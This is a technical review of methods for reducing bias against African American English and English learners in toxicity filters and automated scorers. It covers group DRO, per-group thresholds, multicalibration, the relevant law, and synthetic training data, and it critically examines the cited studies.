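Surana points out that temperature scaling can't correct errors that differ between groups, because it adjusts every score with the same single number. For Group DRO, the paper's explanation is that the filter's confidence no longer reflected its correctness. That may be too pessimistic, since the filter's overall AUC was still 0.928, which means its ranking of comments was still informative. Scores that are too high across the board need to be lowered, and temperature scaling can't do that because it leaves a score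 of 0.5 unchanged. An adjustment that also shifts scores might have worked better.

Group thresholds, which give each group its own cut-off, did little to narrow the ordinary filter's error gaps. Surana searched the validation data for the cut-off that brought each identity's error rate closest to the background's. On the test data, the gap for comments about white people fell from 19.9 points to 19.7, and the gap for comments about Muslims grew from 9.3 to 11.2. Where harmless and toxic comments have the same high scores, no cut-off can separate them. The groups' small size can't have helped either, since a cut-off chosen on a few hundred comments may not suit the next few hundred.

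Abstention means leaving the filter's least confident decisions to a person. It worked well for the ordinary filter overall, but much less well for comments about white people.

| Share of comments the filter decides | Overall error rate | Error gap, white | Error gap, Muslim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.35% | 19.9 points | 9.3 points |
| 90% | 2.41% | 13.1 points | 2.2 points |
| 80% | 1.26% | 13.5 points | 0.8 points |
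| 70% | 0.75% | 11.4 points | 3.7 points |

The filter was confident in many of its mistakes on comments about white people, so they never reached the human reviewer. With Group DRO, the error rate among the filter's remaining decisions rose instead of falling as it sent more of the uncertain ones to the reviewer.

Surana recommends reweighting over Group DRO because reweighting is better calibrated overall and abstention still partly works with it. The same results favour ordinary training over both methods for a platform that automatically removes comments with very high scores.

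### How far to trust the comparison

The study is a weak test of Group DRO because the background group ended up with 83% of the weight. Surana had cut the step size from 0.01 to 0.001 to stabilise training. The cause may be the batch size of 16 comments, since a group that makes up 1% of the data would be missing from about 85% of random batches. Its weight can't grow in those batches because it has no loss there, whereas the background group's weight can grow in nearly every batch. If most of the 83% went to toxic background comments, that would also explain why scores rose for everyone.

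Several groups in the test set are small, with 146 comments about Black people, 129 about gay and lesbian people and 83 about Jewish people. The listed groups add up to 20,644 comments, more than the 20,000 in the test set, so some comments must be counted more than once.

The calibration figures for Group DRO are also inconsistent. The abstract gives 0.118 as the global error, but the detailed results give 0.118 as the background error and 0.134 as the overall error. The background is 91% of the test set and no listed group has an error above about 0.145, so the overall error should be close to 0.12 if all the calculations used the same bins. The general pattern probably still holds, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

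Surana also ran the ordinary filter on HateXplain, a dataset of social media posts, where its AUC fell from 0.940 to 0.564, little better than chance. Part of the drop may come from a different definition of toxicity, since only posts labelled as hate speech counted as toxic there. Even so, the drop is a reason not to assume that results from Civil Comments carry over to tweets, let alone tweets in AAE.

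### Group DRO on dialect itself

Little direct evidence exists on dialect. Two studies, from 2021 and 2026, have applied Group DRO to groups that combine dialect with toxicity labels.

In *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021) used the Davidson and Founta tweets. They used Blodgett and colleagues' model to sort the tweets into African American, white-aligned, Hispanic and other categories, then split each category by toxicity label. This gave 12 groups for the Davidson data and 16 for the Founta data. They trained a small network on the Davidson data and BERT on the Founta data. The table compares filters they selected using group labels on the validation set.

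| Data | Training | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Ordinary | 53.2% | 69.6% |
| Davidson | Group DRO | 74.5% | 65.8% |
| Founta | Ordinary | 34.1% | 78.8% |
| Founta | Group DRO | 55.2% | 72.4% |

The 21-point gains may have little to do with dialect, because the worst group could be one with a rare label, such as hateful tweets in mainstream English. Michel and colleagues also merged all groups with fewer than 100 test tweets when they computed worst-group accuracy. Xia and colleagues had only 49 harmless AAE tweets in their Davidson test set. If Michel and colleagues had similarly few, they merged the group most at risk from dialect bias with other groups.

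On the Davidson data, group DRO's worst-group accuracy is higher than its average accuracy, which is impossible if both cover the same tweets with the same weights. The apparent four-point drop in average accuracy on that dataset is therefore hard to interpret. On the Founta data, the drop was about six points.

That study's main purpose was to test a method that needs no group labels for training. A separate language model learns which kinds of tweets the filter gets wrong and raises their weight. Without group labels even for validation, the method reached a worst-group accuracy of 69.1% on the Davidson data, against 53.2% for ordinary training, and average accuracy hardly changed. On the Founta data it reached 30.3%, against 19.6%, but results varied widely between runs.

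The more recent study, *Not Safe for All*, trained DistilBERT to filter prompts for image generators, using the prompts that GPT-5.4 had translated into five dialects. Six varieties of English and two labels made 12 groups. Each translation kept the label of its original, so annotators' misreadings of dialect could not affect the results. The researchers varied the share of mainstream English in the training data while keeping the total size fixed, and ran each experiment ten times.

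A filter trained only on mainstream English had a worst-group accuracy of 68.2%. Its false positive rate on the dialects differed from its rate on mainstream English by 11.5 percentage points on average. When 99.5% of the training data was mainstream English, the methods compared as follows.

| Training | Worst-group accuracy | Average gap in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.6% | 5.2 points |
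| Equal sampling of groups | 90.8% | 3.0 points |
| Equal sampling and worst-group loss (Group DRO) | 91.5% | 2.9 points |

Nearly all of the improvement came from sampling the groups equally. The worst-group loss added less than a point, far below the standard deviation between runs of about 17 points. Once dialects made up at least 1% of the training data, even ordinary training kept the gap under 0.2 points.

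That 1% is only about 42 of the roughly 4,150 training prompts, or around eight per dialect. Real filters will probably need more. The harmless prompts came from photo captions and the toxic ones from a collection of risky prompts, so a filter could do well by learning to recognise the source. With balanced data, accuracy was close to 100%, far higher than any filter achieved in the studies of tweets. The researchers also warn that no native speakers had checked the translations.

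Michel and colleagues did not test equal sampling, so equal sampling could account for much of their 21-point gains too. It is also easier to set up than Group DRO because it has no group weights to update and no extra step size to tune. Both methods need some correctly labelled harmless AAE texts.

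## Separate decision thresholds for each group

A platform that uses a toxicity filter chooses a cut-off score, such as 0.5, and acts on the texts that reach it. If the filter scores harmless African American English (AAE) too high, the platform can use a higher cut-off for AAE without retraining the model. To do this, it has to know, or guess, which texts are in AAE.

### Two ways to choose the cut-offs

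A developer can recalibrate the scores within each group by replacing each score with the proportion of the group's texts with that score that are toxic. Suppose half of the AAE texts with a score of 0.70 are toxic, and so are half of the mainstream English texts with a score of 0.50. Both scores become 0.5. If the platform then removes every text with a recalibrated score of at least 0.5, it is in effect applying a cut-off of 0.70 to the original scores for AAE and 0.50 to those for mainstream English.

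The other option is to choose cut-offs that give each group the same error rates, whatever the scores mean. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defines two versions of this goal. Equalised odds means the groups have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. Equal opportunity requires equal error rates only among people who merit the better outcome, such as borrowers who would repay a loan. For a toxicity filter, those are people who write harmless texts, so equal opportunity requires equal false positive rates but allows the rate of missed abuse to differ between groups.

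Changing a cut-off doesn't change how texts are ranked within a group, and recalibration normally doesn't either. If a filter scores friendly AAE banter higher than real threats in AAE, neither method can correct that.

### A worked example

Suppose a filter has given these toxicity scores to ten texts in each dialect:

| | Harmless texts | Toxic texts |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.45, 0.60 | 0.40, 0.55, 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 |
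| AAE | 0.25, 0.45, 0.55, 0.65, 0.85 | 0.60, 0.75, 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 |

With a cut-off of 0.50 for everyone, the filter flags one of the five harmless mainstream texts and misses one of the five toxic ones, so both error rates are 20%. For AAE, it flags three of the five harmless texts and misses no toxic ones. To equalise the error rates, the developer tries other cut-offs for AAE and computes both rates for each:

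| Cut-off for AAE | Harmless AAE texts flagged | Toxic AAE texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 60% | 0% |
| 0.60 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.70 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.90 | 0% | 60% |

A cut-off of 0.70 gives AAE the same error rates as mainstream English, clearing two harmless texts but letting one toxic text through. A cut-off of 0.60 would clear one harmless text and miss no toxic ones, but harmless AAE texts would still be flagged at twice the rate of harmless mainstream texts.

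Often no single cut-off matches both rates. If the toxic AAE text at 0.75 had scored 0.62, a cut-off of 0.70 would flag 20% of the harmless AAE texts and miss 40% of the toxic ones, while a cut-off of 0.60 would flag 40% and miss none. Hardt and colleagues allow the system to choose between cut-offs at random. Using 0.60 for a random half of the AAE texts and 0.70 for the rest would, on average, flag 30% of the harmless texts and miss 20% of the toxic ones. To match those rates for mainstream English, the platform would have to flag more harmless mainstream texts than necessary, which helps nobody. The random choice, which equal opportunity doesn't require, would also make it hard to explain to users why one post stayed up and an identical one didn't.

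### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

If toxicity is more common in one group's texts than in another's, a filter generally can't be equally trustworthy for both groups and also make errors at the same rates. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed this with an identity that holds for any yes-or-no decision:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

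Here p is the share of the group's texts that are toxic, PPV (positive predictive value, another name for precision) is the share of flags that are correct, and FNR is the false negative rate. Suppose PPV is 0.8 and FNR is 0.2 for two groups, but 30% of one group's texts are toxic and only 10% of the other's. For every 1,000 texts in each group:

| | 30% toxic | 10% toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic texts | 300 | 100 |
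| Toxic texts flagged | 240 | 80 |
| Harmless texts flagged | 60 | 20 |
| All harmless texts | 700 | 900 |
| False positive rate | 8.6% | 2.2% |

A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, but a harmless text is almost four times as likely to be flagged in the first group. Chouldechova studied scores that predict whether defendants in the United States will reoffend. In her data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had reoffended, so a score whose predictions were equally reliable for both groups had to have unequal error rates.

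*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows the cost of forcing the rates to match.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses a simulation in which scores are calibrated in both groups, but about 50% of cases are positive in group A and about 30% in group B. With a cut-off of 0.50 for everyone, the false positive rate is 26.7% in group A and 9.3% in group B. Lowering group B's cut-off to 0.30 raises its false positive rate to 26.9%, close to group A's. It also cuts group B's false negative rate from 52.6% to 26.6%, close to group A's 28.2%.

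The error rates now nearly match, but group B has almost three times as many false positives as before, and group A is no better off. The share of group B's flags that are correct falls from 68.5% to about 54%. Because the scores are calibrated, the system now flags group B cases that are only 30% likely to be positive, while passing group A cases that are 49% likely to be. Raising group A's cut-off instead would avoid the extra false positives in group B, but the system would then miss more of group A's true positives.

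### When the share of toxic texts is itself wrong

For dialect, a difference in p may come from the annotators. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 AAE texts are toxic, but annotators have also marked 200 harmless ones as toxic, so p appears to be 30% instead of 10%. A filter trained on these labels flags 240 of the 300 texts labelled toxic and 60 of the 700 labelled harmless, which gives a measured false positive rate of 8.6%. If it flags the 200 mislabelled texts at the same rate as the truly toxic ones, it flags 160 of them. It has then flagged 220 of the 900 harmless texts, so its true false positive rate is 24.4% and its true PPV is about 27%, compared with a measured PPV of 80%.

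Recalibrating on these labels would preserve the annotators' mistakes, because it makes the scores match the labels. Equalising the measured false positive rates would help somewhat, since a higher cut-off for AAE would also clear some of the misread texts. The true false positive rates could still remain far apart, however. The developer needs a set of texts with reliable labels before choosing any cut-off.

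### Tests on toxicity filters

There is very little published evidence on separate cut-offs for dialects. In *Differential Tweetment*, Ball-Burack, Lee and colleagues (2021) tested two methods for reducing bias against AAE in filters for harmful tweets, but both changed the training rather than the cut-offs. One resampled the training data, and the other used adversarial training. Both kept accuracy high relative to the original filters and reduced the bias "in many cases", but the effects varied widely between datasets. The researchers took this as a reason to doubt that such filters work predictably outside the setting in which they were developed.

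Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, shows why a single cut-off can't solve the problem. He ran toxic-bert, a widely used open toxicity filter, on 10,000 tweets in AAE and 10,000 in mainstream English, as labelled by Blodgett and colleagues' model. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for AAE and 0.15 for mainstream English. He treated every tweet as harmless and found a higher false positive rate for AAE at every cut-off except the extremes.

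Ghimire's conclusion that no threshold is fair holds for a shared threshold, but his results also imply that a higher threshold for AAE could equalise the false positive rates. The test includes no tweets labelled toxic, so it can't measure how much abuse this would let through. The two sets of tweets also differ in content, so differences in topic or swearing may explain some of the gap in false positive rates.

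Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Your fairness may vary*, tested three ways of adjusting a finished toxicity filter, including Hardt and colleagues' method. They grouped comments by whether they mention religion, race or gender, not by dialect. They compared comments that mention a topic with comments that don't on two measures, the false positive rate and the share of toxic comments caught, and reported the larger difference. The table gives this difference for BERT on news comments before and after applying Fair Score Transformer, which adjusts the scores to bring the groups' averages closer together among toxic comments and among harmless ones.

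| Comments that mention | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Gender or sexual orientation | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Race | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Muslims | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Black people | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| LGBT people | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The adjustment takes a minute or two on an ordinary laptop. It could halve the gap for religion while lowering accuracy by about 2%. Hardt and colleagues' method also reduced the gap substantially, with some loss of accuracy. However, Baldini and colleagues don't report how many more toxic comments got through, and this can't be determined from a gap that combines the two kinds of error.

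The small improvement for race may be noise. Retraining the same model with a different random seed changed the gap by up to 0.05 on these comments, and by 0.15 or more for several models on the smaller HateXplain dataset. Accuracy barely changed, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would not notice the change in the gap. Cut-offs chosen for one version of a filter therefore need checking after each retraining. The results also depend on the filter and the groups, since Surana found that separate cut-offs for each identity barely narrowed the gaps in error rates.

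### Calibrating many groups at once

Recalibrating one group at a time is awkward when groups overlap. A text can be in AAE, very short and full of slang, and a correction for short texts may interfere with the correction for AAE. Multicalibration requires the scores to be right on average for every listed group, within every range of scores. *MCGrad* (2025) presents a tool for doing this at the scale of large web companies.

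The usual procedure repeatedly finds a group and a range of scores where the average score is wrong, and corrects those scores. Suppose AAE texts with scores between 0.7 and 0.8 have an average score of 0.75, but only 55% of them are toxic. The procedure lowers those scores by 0.20, which reduces the average squared error on these texts by 0.20², or 0.04. It then corrects the next mismatch, which the previous correction may have created. Because each correction lowers the total squared error, the procedure never returns to an earlier set of scores.

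A filter can be well calibrated without being useful. If 10% of AAE texts and 10% of mainstream texts are toxic, a filter that gives every text a score of 0.1 is perfectly calibrated for both dialects but can't distinguish toxic texts from the rest. Multicalibration also doesn't equalise error rates, because Chouldechova's identity still applies.

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) is the most detailed recent test on language models that judge which of two answers a person would prefer. It multicalibrates the judge's stated confidence, using human preferences as labels. The inputs are that confidence and a numerical summary of how the two answers differ. Across five datasets, the median reduction in calibration error was about 64% for groups based on answer order (compared with 36% for the best existing method), 60% for groups based on answer length (compared with 22%), and 46% for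 groups based on whether an answer came from the judge's own model family (compared with 31%). Accuracy also rose by about 4.6 percentage points on average, so there was no trade-off between bias and accuracy in this test.

The study didn't test dialect, but its mathematics is relevant to it. The tool can correct a bias that nobody has named if the numerical summary captures the pattern of errors. If the summary captures neither the errors nor the group, a bias can remain, and the researchers construct cases in which its size is

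ρ / (the group's share of the data)

where ρ measures how much of the judge's error and of the group membership the tool can't see. If ρ is 0.02, the judge's confidence is off by 0.04 for a group that makes up half of the data, but by 0.4 for one that makes up 5%. Telling the tool which texts belong to the group removes this term. In the experiments, doing so reduced the remaining error for answer length by another 32% on average.

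This is an argument for giving the tool dialect labels, especially because African American English (AAE) is rare in most datasets. But calibration error is hard to estimate for small groups because they supply few examples. The tool also learns from human preferences, so if the people who supplied those preferences marked AAE down, even a perfectly multicalibrated judge would mark it down too.

For toxicity filters, *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) adapts the method to incomplete labels, such as when people have marked only some of the positive examples. Its data include 447,998 online comments. The 13 groups are again based on the identities that comments mention, so dialect remains untested.

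### Cut-offs that depend on the text

A developer can base the threshold on measurable features of the text, which avoids guessing anything about the writer. *Group-Adaptive Threshold Optimization* (2025) does this for detectors of AI-written text, with groups based on features such as length and writing style. Across nine detectors and three datasets, it reduced disparities on five fairness measures by 27.4% and lowered accuracy by less than 0.1%. *MoSEs* (2025) estimates a threshold for each text from its style, so it doesn't need fixed groups.

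Text length shows why developers should measure these effects instead of assuming them. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026), another study of AI-text detection, gives an example in which a cut-off chosen for texts of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) was already strict enough for texts of 10. Scores for short texts vary more, and a calculation based only on this predicts a false positive rate of 36% for the 10-token texts. But the average score of human writing also changes with length, and allowing for that lowers the prediction to about 2.5%. Raising the cut-off for short texts would only have made the detector miss more machine-written ones.

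The same study shows that a better cut-off can't help when human and machine texts have similar scores. The detector then needs longer texts to tell them apart, and halving the average difference between their scores quadruples the length required.

### Detecting dialect in use

A dialect cut-off depends on a dialect detector for as long as the filter is in use, as does the specialist classifier of Halevy and colleagues. In the worked example, a cut-off of 0.70 lowered the false positive rate on AAE from 60% to 20%. If the detector found only 74% of AAE texts, as Spliethöver and colleagues' did, and missed the others at random, the filter would still apply the old cut-off to 26% of the harmless AAE texts, and the overall false positive rate on AAE would be about 30%. The filter could also miss abuse that the detector mistook for AAE, as Halevy and colleagues' system did.

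A real dialect detector's mistakes are unlikely to be random. A detector that relies on spelling will tend to miss writers who use AAE grammar with standard spelling, so they would not benefit from a separate threshold. *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness* (2024), a case study of Twitter, warns that careless use of inferred demographic labels can worsen disparities when the labels are less accurate for some groups. It also notes the ethical problem of inferring sensitive facts about people without their consent.

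Garg and colleagues raise a similar objection because a dialect label can serve as a proxy for race. They prefer dialect labels from human annotators, or methods that need no labels. Human labels are practical for a test set, but a platform can't have annotators label every post before deciding whether to remove it.

A system can at least take the detector's uncertainty into account. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) handles cases where the group is unknown by estimating the probability that an example belongs to each group and using those probabilities in the decision. The system can then treat a text with a 55% chance of being in AAE differently from one with a 95% chance. The result still depends on how accurate those probabilities are.

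### The law on group-specific scoring

In the United States, section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban therefore covers both group recalibration and group thresholds. Congress passed it after public employment offices reported some applicants' test scores as percentiles within their own racial group. It would matter for a model that grades job applicants' written answers, but it doesn't apply to a social network's moderation of posts.

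The section doesn't mention dialect, so an employer could argue that a dialect isn't a race. But the usual detector was trained to recognise AAE using the racial make-up of neighbourhoods, and a court could well treat a cut-off based on it as a racial cut-off. An employer would take less legal risk by retraining the grader and then scoring everyone the same way.

In the European Union, data that reveal a person's ethnic origin have special protection, and an inferred dialect may count as such data. The AI Act of 2024 allowed developers of high-risk systems to process specially protected data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes many essay scorers and hiring tools, but not ordinary social media moderation. In its proposal for the 2026 amendments, known as the Omnibus, the European Commission sought to extend the permission to other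 AI systems.

The 2024 rules suit a one-off correction better than permanent separate cut-offs for each dialect. They required developers to delete the protected data once the bias was corrected, or sooner if the retention period ended. A platform with separate cut-offs would have to keep inferring dialects for as long as it used the filter.

### The case for using the group openly

Separate cut-offs have a strong theoretical justification when the group is known. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* notes that the most accurate decisions that satisfy a rule such as equalised odds come from applying a cut-off to each group's scores, sometimes with some randomness. Anyone who knows the two cut-offs can also see how much more lenient the system is towards one group, and the platform can change them in minutes.

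Many developers prefer to use group labels only in training, so that the finished model applies the same rule to everyone. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2018), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, argue that this can be worse than setting separate cut-offs. In their example, a hiring model must select men and women at similar rates but isn't given applicants' sex. If women in the data tend to have longer hair, the model can meet its target by favouring long hair. This helps men with long hair and harms women with short hair, although hair has nothing to do with the job. A separate cut-off for women would help women whatever their hair length, and would keep the applicants of each sex in order of merit.

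A toxicity filter trained to flag AAE and mainstream tweets equally often may become lenient towards a few conspicuous spellings, which would not help AAE speakers who don't use them.

The argument is weaker for dialect than for sex, because a platform usually has to infer dialect from the same spellings. A dialect cut-off would then favour conspicuous AAE too. But auditors could still see the rule and test the detector separately from the filter, which is much harder when both are part of the same model.

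## Adding English learners' writing to the training of answer scorers

When a scorer ranks an English learner's correct answer in a science test below another English learner's weaker answer, separate cut-offs and recalibration can't fix the ranking. The developer has to change what the scorer learns, for instance by adding the kind of answer its training data lacks.

Training data for answer scorers often lacks good answers by English learners (students whom their schools class as still learning the language). In *BRIDGE the Gap*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied short answers that grade 8 students wrote for the California Science Test, which human raters had scored 0, 1 or 2. English learners wrote about 14% of the answers. On the median question, only 3.76% of the learners' answers earned 2 points, so top-scoring answers by learners made up about one in 190 of all answers. A scorer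 trained on such data gets nearly all its examples of top answers from fluent writers, so it can learn to give points for fluent phrasing.

### Is scarcity the whole cause?

The number of good learner answers probably also matters, in addition to their share. At that median rate, a question with 200 learner answers would have seven or eight top-scoring ones, while a question with 30,000 would have more than 1,100. Ordinary training gives these answers the same small weight in the average in both cases, but the larger dataset has far more phrasings to learn from. Wang and colleagues trained only on small samples, so their results don't show how much of the bias would disappear with more data.

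With a larger training set, the evidence of a penalty is less clear. Kwako and Ormerod (2024), in *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, trained the language model XLNet on 12,422 persuasive essays and tested it on 10,356 others. Among essays with the same human score, the model scored English learners 0.10 standard deviations lower than other students, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of groups compared. The choice of model matters too. *Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring* (2024) compares nine essay scorers and reports that, on one essay topic, one scorer had a disparity of 0.306 by English learner status, while five others had no significant disparity on the same measure. Both studies are peer-reviewed audits, and neither tests a fix.

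Scarce training data also can't explain a bias in models that never trained on the test's answers. In *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations*, Feser and Tschisgale (2026) compared eleven scorers on 116 explanations by German ninth-graders of why an astronaut can't hear a colleague shouting in space until their helmets touch. An expert had given each explanation one rating for understanding (0 to 2) and another for vocabulary and sentence structure (0 to 4), ignoring spelling. Nine scorers were classifiers trained on these answers. The other two, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, received only the scoring rules in a prompt.

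All eleven scorers were more likely to score an answer below the expert's score when its language was weaker. Each point lost on the language scale multiplied the odds of underscoring by between 1.3 and 3.9, though the link was statistically significant for only five scorers. Feser and Tschisgale suggest that imprecise wording hides evidence of understanding. If so, adding good learner answers to the training data may help a classifier find that evidence, but it would not help a model that works from a prompt alone. The study is small, and it measures how well students wrote in German rather than whether German was their first language.

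### Measuring what the scorer adds

Human raters may already give learners fewer top scores than other students. Wang and colleagues measured how much the scorer adds to that difference. For each group g, let

p_true(g) = share of the group's answers to which raters gave 2 points

p_pred(g) = share of the group's answers to which the scorer gives 2 points

They then define

bias amplification = [p_pred(others) − p_pred(learners)] − [p_true(others) − p_true(learners)]

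A group's two shares can differ only because of the scorer's mistakes. Write U_g for the share of all the group's answers that the scorer wrongly raises to 2 points, and D_g for the share that it wrongly lowers from 2 points. Then

p_pred(g) = p_true(g) + U_g − D_g

Putting this into the definition cancels the true shares and leaves

bias amplification = (U_others − U_learners) + (D_learners − D_others)

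Amplification is therefore positive when the scorer is too generous to other students, too harsh on learners, or both.

Suppose English learners and other students each wrote 1,000 answers. Raters gave 2 points to 250 of the other students' answers and 80 of the learners', a gap of 17 percentage points. The scorer wrongly raises 30 of the other students' answers to 2 points and wrongly lowers 20 from 2 points, so 260 get 2 points. It wrongly raises 10 of the learners' answers and lowers 25, so 65 get 2 points. The gap is now 19.5 percentage points, and the amplification is (0.030 − 0.010) + (0.025 − 0.020) = 0.025.

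However, mistakes in opposite directions cancel. If the scorer still lowered 25 good learner answers but raised 35 weak ones instead of 10, the amplification would be zero, even though no good answer would score better than before and 25 more weak answers would score too high.

The researchers also measured the excess score gap, which is the difference between the groups' average scores under the scorer minus the same difference under human raters. Both measures treat the raters' gap as correct. If raters marked learners down for their English, a scorer that did exactly the same would show no amplification and no excess gap.

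### Putting a good answer into a learner's phrasing

The BRIDGE method combines top answers by fluent students with lower-scoring answers by English learners, both of which are easy to find. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, rewrites the content of a fluent student's top answer in the phrasing of a learner's answer.

In an invented example, a fluent student explains why ice melts sooner on a metal plate than on a wooden one by writing "Metal conducts heat better than wood, so energy reaches the ice more quickly." A version in a learner's phrasing might be "The metal it pass the heat more fast than wood, so more energy is go to the ice." The scientific explanation is the same, so the developer adds the new answer to the training data with a score of 2.

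A second model, the discriminator, then filters out unconvincing results. It is trained on a mixture of real and generated answers to estimate the probability that a student wrote each one, and the developer keeps only generated answers that score above 0.6. This removes texts that are too polished, but it doesn't check the science. A rewrite that sounds like a student's but has lost a necessary fact could pass and would still be labeled with the top score. The discriminator is also a kind of AI-text detector, and such detectors can make mistakes on learners' writing.

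BRIDGE depends on separating content from style. To support this, Wang and colleagues showed that a simple classifier could often tell learners' answers from other students' answers with the same score (AUC between 0.794 and 0.830). They argue that equal scores mean comparable content, so the remaining difference must be style. This inference is a little too strong for a three-point scale, because two answers can both earn 1 point for different partial knowledge, and one group may make a particular mistake more often.

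### A test with 20 added answers

To have enough good learner answers for testing, Wang and colleagues chose five questions with about 200,000 answers each, including about 30,000 by learners. They set aside 15% of the answers for validation and 15% for testing, and kept only 1% of the training portion to imitate a small test programme. That left about 1,400 training answers per question, about 200 of them by learners. Based on the totals for each question, between 5 and 26 of those learner answers would have been top answers.

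The scorer was BERT. Each method added 20 top learner answers to its training data. Oversampling copied existing ones, paraphrasing had GPT-4o reword existing ones, and BRIDGE generated new ones from fluent students' content. As a comparison, the researchers also added 20 real answers from the unused 99%. They trained every version with ten random seeds. These are the average amplification figures:

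| Question | Nothing added | Oversampling | Paraphrasing | BRIDGE | Real answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0097 | 0.0107 | 0.0082 | −0.0014 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.0132 | 0.0121 | 0.0132 | 0.0097 | 0.0088 |
| 3 | 0.0073 | 0.0036 | 0.0075 | 0.0031 | 0.0034 |
| 4 | 0.0156 | 0.0200 | 0.0223 | 0.0170 | 0.0170 |
| 5 | 0.0135 | 0.0119 | 0.0142 | 0.0050 | 0.0131 |

On average across the five questions, BRIDGE removed about 44% of the amplification, and adding the real answers removed about 24%. Oversampling removed only 2%, and paraphrasing increased it by 10%. This makes sense if the scorer's training answers lack variety, since copying or rewording a handful of answers adds very little of it.

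BRIDGE's best result was on question 5, where it cut the excess score gap from 0.0134 to 0.0009. Accuracy went from 91.46% to 91.36%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

BRIDGE failed on question 4. Amplification rose slightly, though by much less than the spread between runs, and the excess score gap barely fell, from 0.0140 to 0.0128. Adding twenty real answers did no better on amplification, so poor imitation of learners is probably not the main reason for the failure. Twenty examples may have been too few for that question, or the bias there may have another cause.

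The discriminator's contribution also varied by question. On question 5, generated answers alone cut the excess gap to 0.0012. On question 1, they cut it from 0.0279 to 0.0154, and filtering cut it further to 0.0079. On question 3, where spot checks found more poor rewrites, the unfiltered answers hardly changed the amplification.

### Small effects and wide spreads

An excess gap of 0.0134 on a scale from 0 to 2 is about one lost point for every 75 learners. The gap in the top scores that raters gave was roughly 11 to 29 times as large as the amplification, and BRIDGE is designed to leave that gap unchanged.

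The results also varied a lot between seeds. On question 5, the average excess gap with BRIDGE was 0.0009, but its standard deviation was 0.0173, larger than the gap BRIDGE was meant to remove. A test company uses one trained scorer, not the average of ten, so it could easily end up with a model that is no fairer than before. It would have to measure the gap on the model it plans to use.

Wang and colleagues report that the improvements on questions 1 and 5 were significant, with p below 0.01. The averages and spreads for question 1 fit that claim. Those for question 5 give a p of about 0.1 for the excess gap and 0.06 for amplification if one treats the two sets of ten runs as independent. A test that paired runs by seed could give a lower p, but the evidence from question 5 is weaker than the fall from 0.0134 to 0.0009 suggests.

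On Question 3, the excess gap went from 0.0032 to −0.0037, which is slightly further from zero and now in the learners' favour. The researchers mark this as the best result because it is the lowest number, but oversampling came closest to zero, at −0.0006.

Good learner answers make up only about 0.4% to 1.8% of the data for each question, so overall accuracy doesn't show whether the scorer got better at recognising them. The study doesn't report how many of them each scorer got right. BRIDGE might have helped the scorer recognise correct science in a learner's phrasing, or it might only have made the scorer give 2 points more often to any answer phrased that way. Amplification would fall in both cases, but reporting U and D separately for learners would distinguish them.

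Wang and colleagues also simulated the shortage only partially, because they chose the best version of each scorer using the full validation set of about 30,000 answers. A programme with only 1,400 scored answers would have to choose using far fewer.

### Matched pairs of essays

A developer can also use existing texts, rather than writing new ones, to train a scorer to represent essays of equal quality similarly. *Mitigating Bias in Automated Essay Scoring for ESL Learners via Contrastive Learning* (Fan and Yun, 2026) tested this on about 30,800 essays. The evidence is weaker than that for BRIDGE. The two authors were at a high school, presented the work at a conference, and used three random seeds.

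They built groups of three essays. Each had an anchor A, an essay P by a writer from the other language group with nearly the same human score, and an essay N whose score differed by more than 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model turns each essay into a list of numbers, and training minimises

max(0, d(A, P) − d(A, N) + 1)

where d is the distance between two lists. If P is at a distance of 3 from the anchor and N at 3.5, the loss is 0.5. It reaches zero once N is at least 1 further away than P. This pulls essays of equal quality together across the language groups and pushes essays of different quality apart. Fan and Yun then trained a new scoring layer on top.

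They measured bias on essays with a human score above 0.8. They calculated how far the model's scores were from the human scores, then compared that gap between native speakers and learners. They used quadratic weighted kappa to measure agreement.

| Method | Agreement | Gap on good essays | Share of gap removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.728 | 0.103 | – |
| Reweighting | 0.732 | 0.094 | 8.7% |
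| Adversarial training | 0.701 | 0.071 | 31.1% |
| Matched pairs, native speakers as anchors only | 0.741 | 0.081 | 21.4% |
| Matched pairs, both groups as anchors | 0.756 | 0.062 | 39.9% |

Reweighting gave each learner essay about 6.5 times its usual influence but barely reduced the gap. Adversarial training, which pushes the model to remove information about the writer's group, reduced the gap much more but lowered agreement with human raters. Matched pairs with both groups as anchors did best on both measures. Fan and Yun also tried FairFil, an earlier contrastive method that doesn't match essays by score. It raised agreement to 0.739 and removed 21.4% of the gap, almost the same result as matched pairs with only native speakers as anchors. Matching by score therefore made a clear difference only when both groups served as anchors.

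The full method also lowered all scores by about 0.03. A uniform shift doesn't affect the gap between the groups, but it could make a student near the pass mark fail. Fan and Yun recommend recalibrating the scores afterwards.

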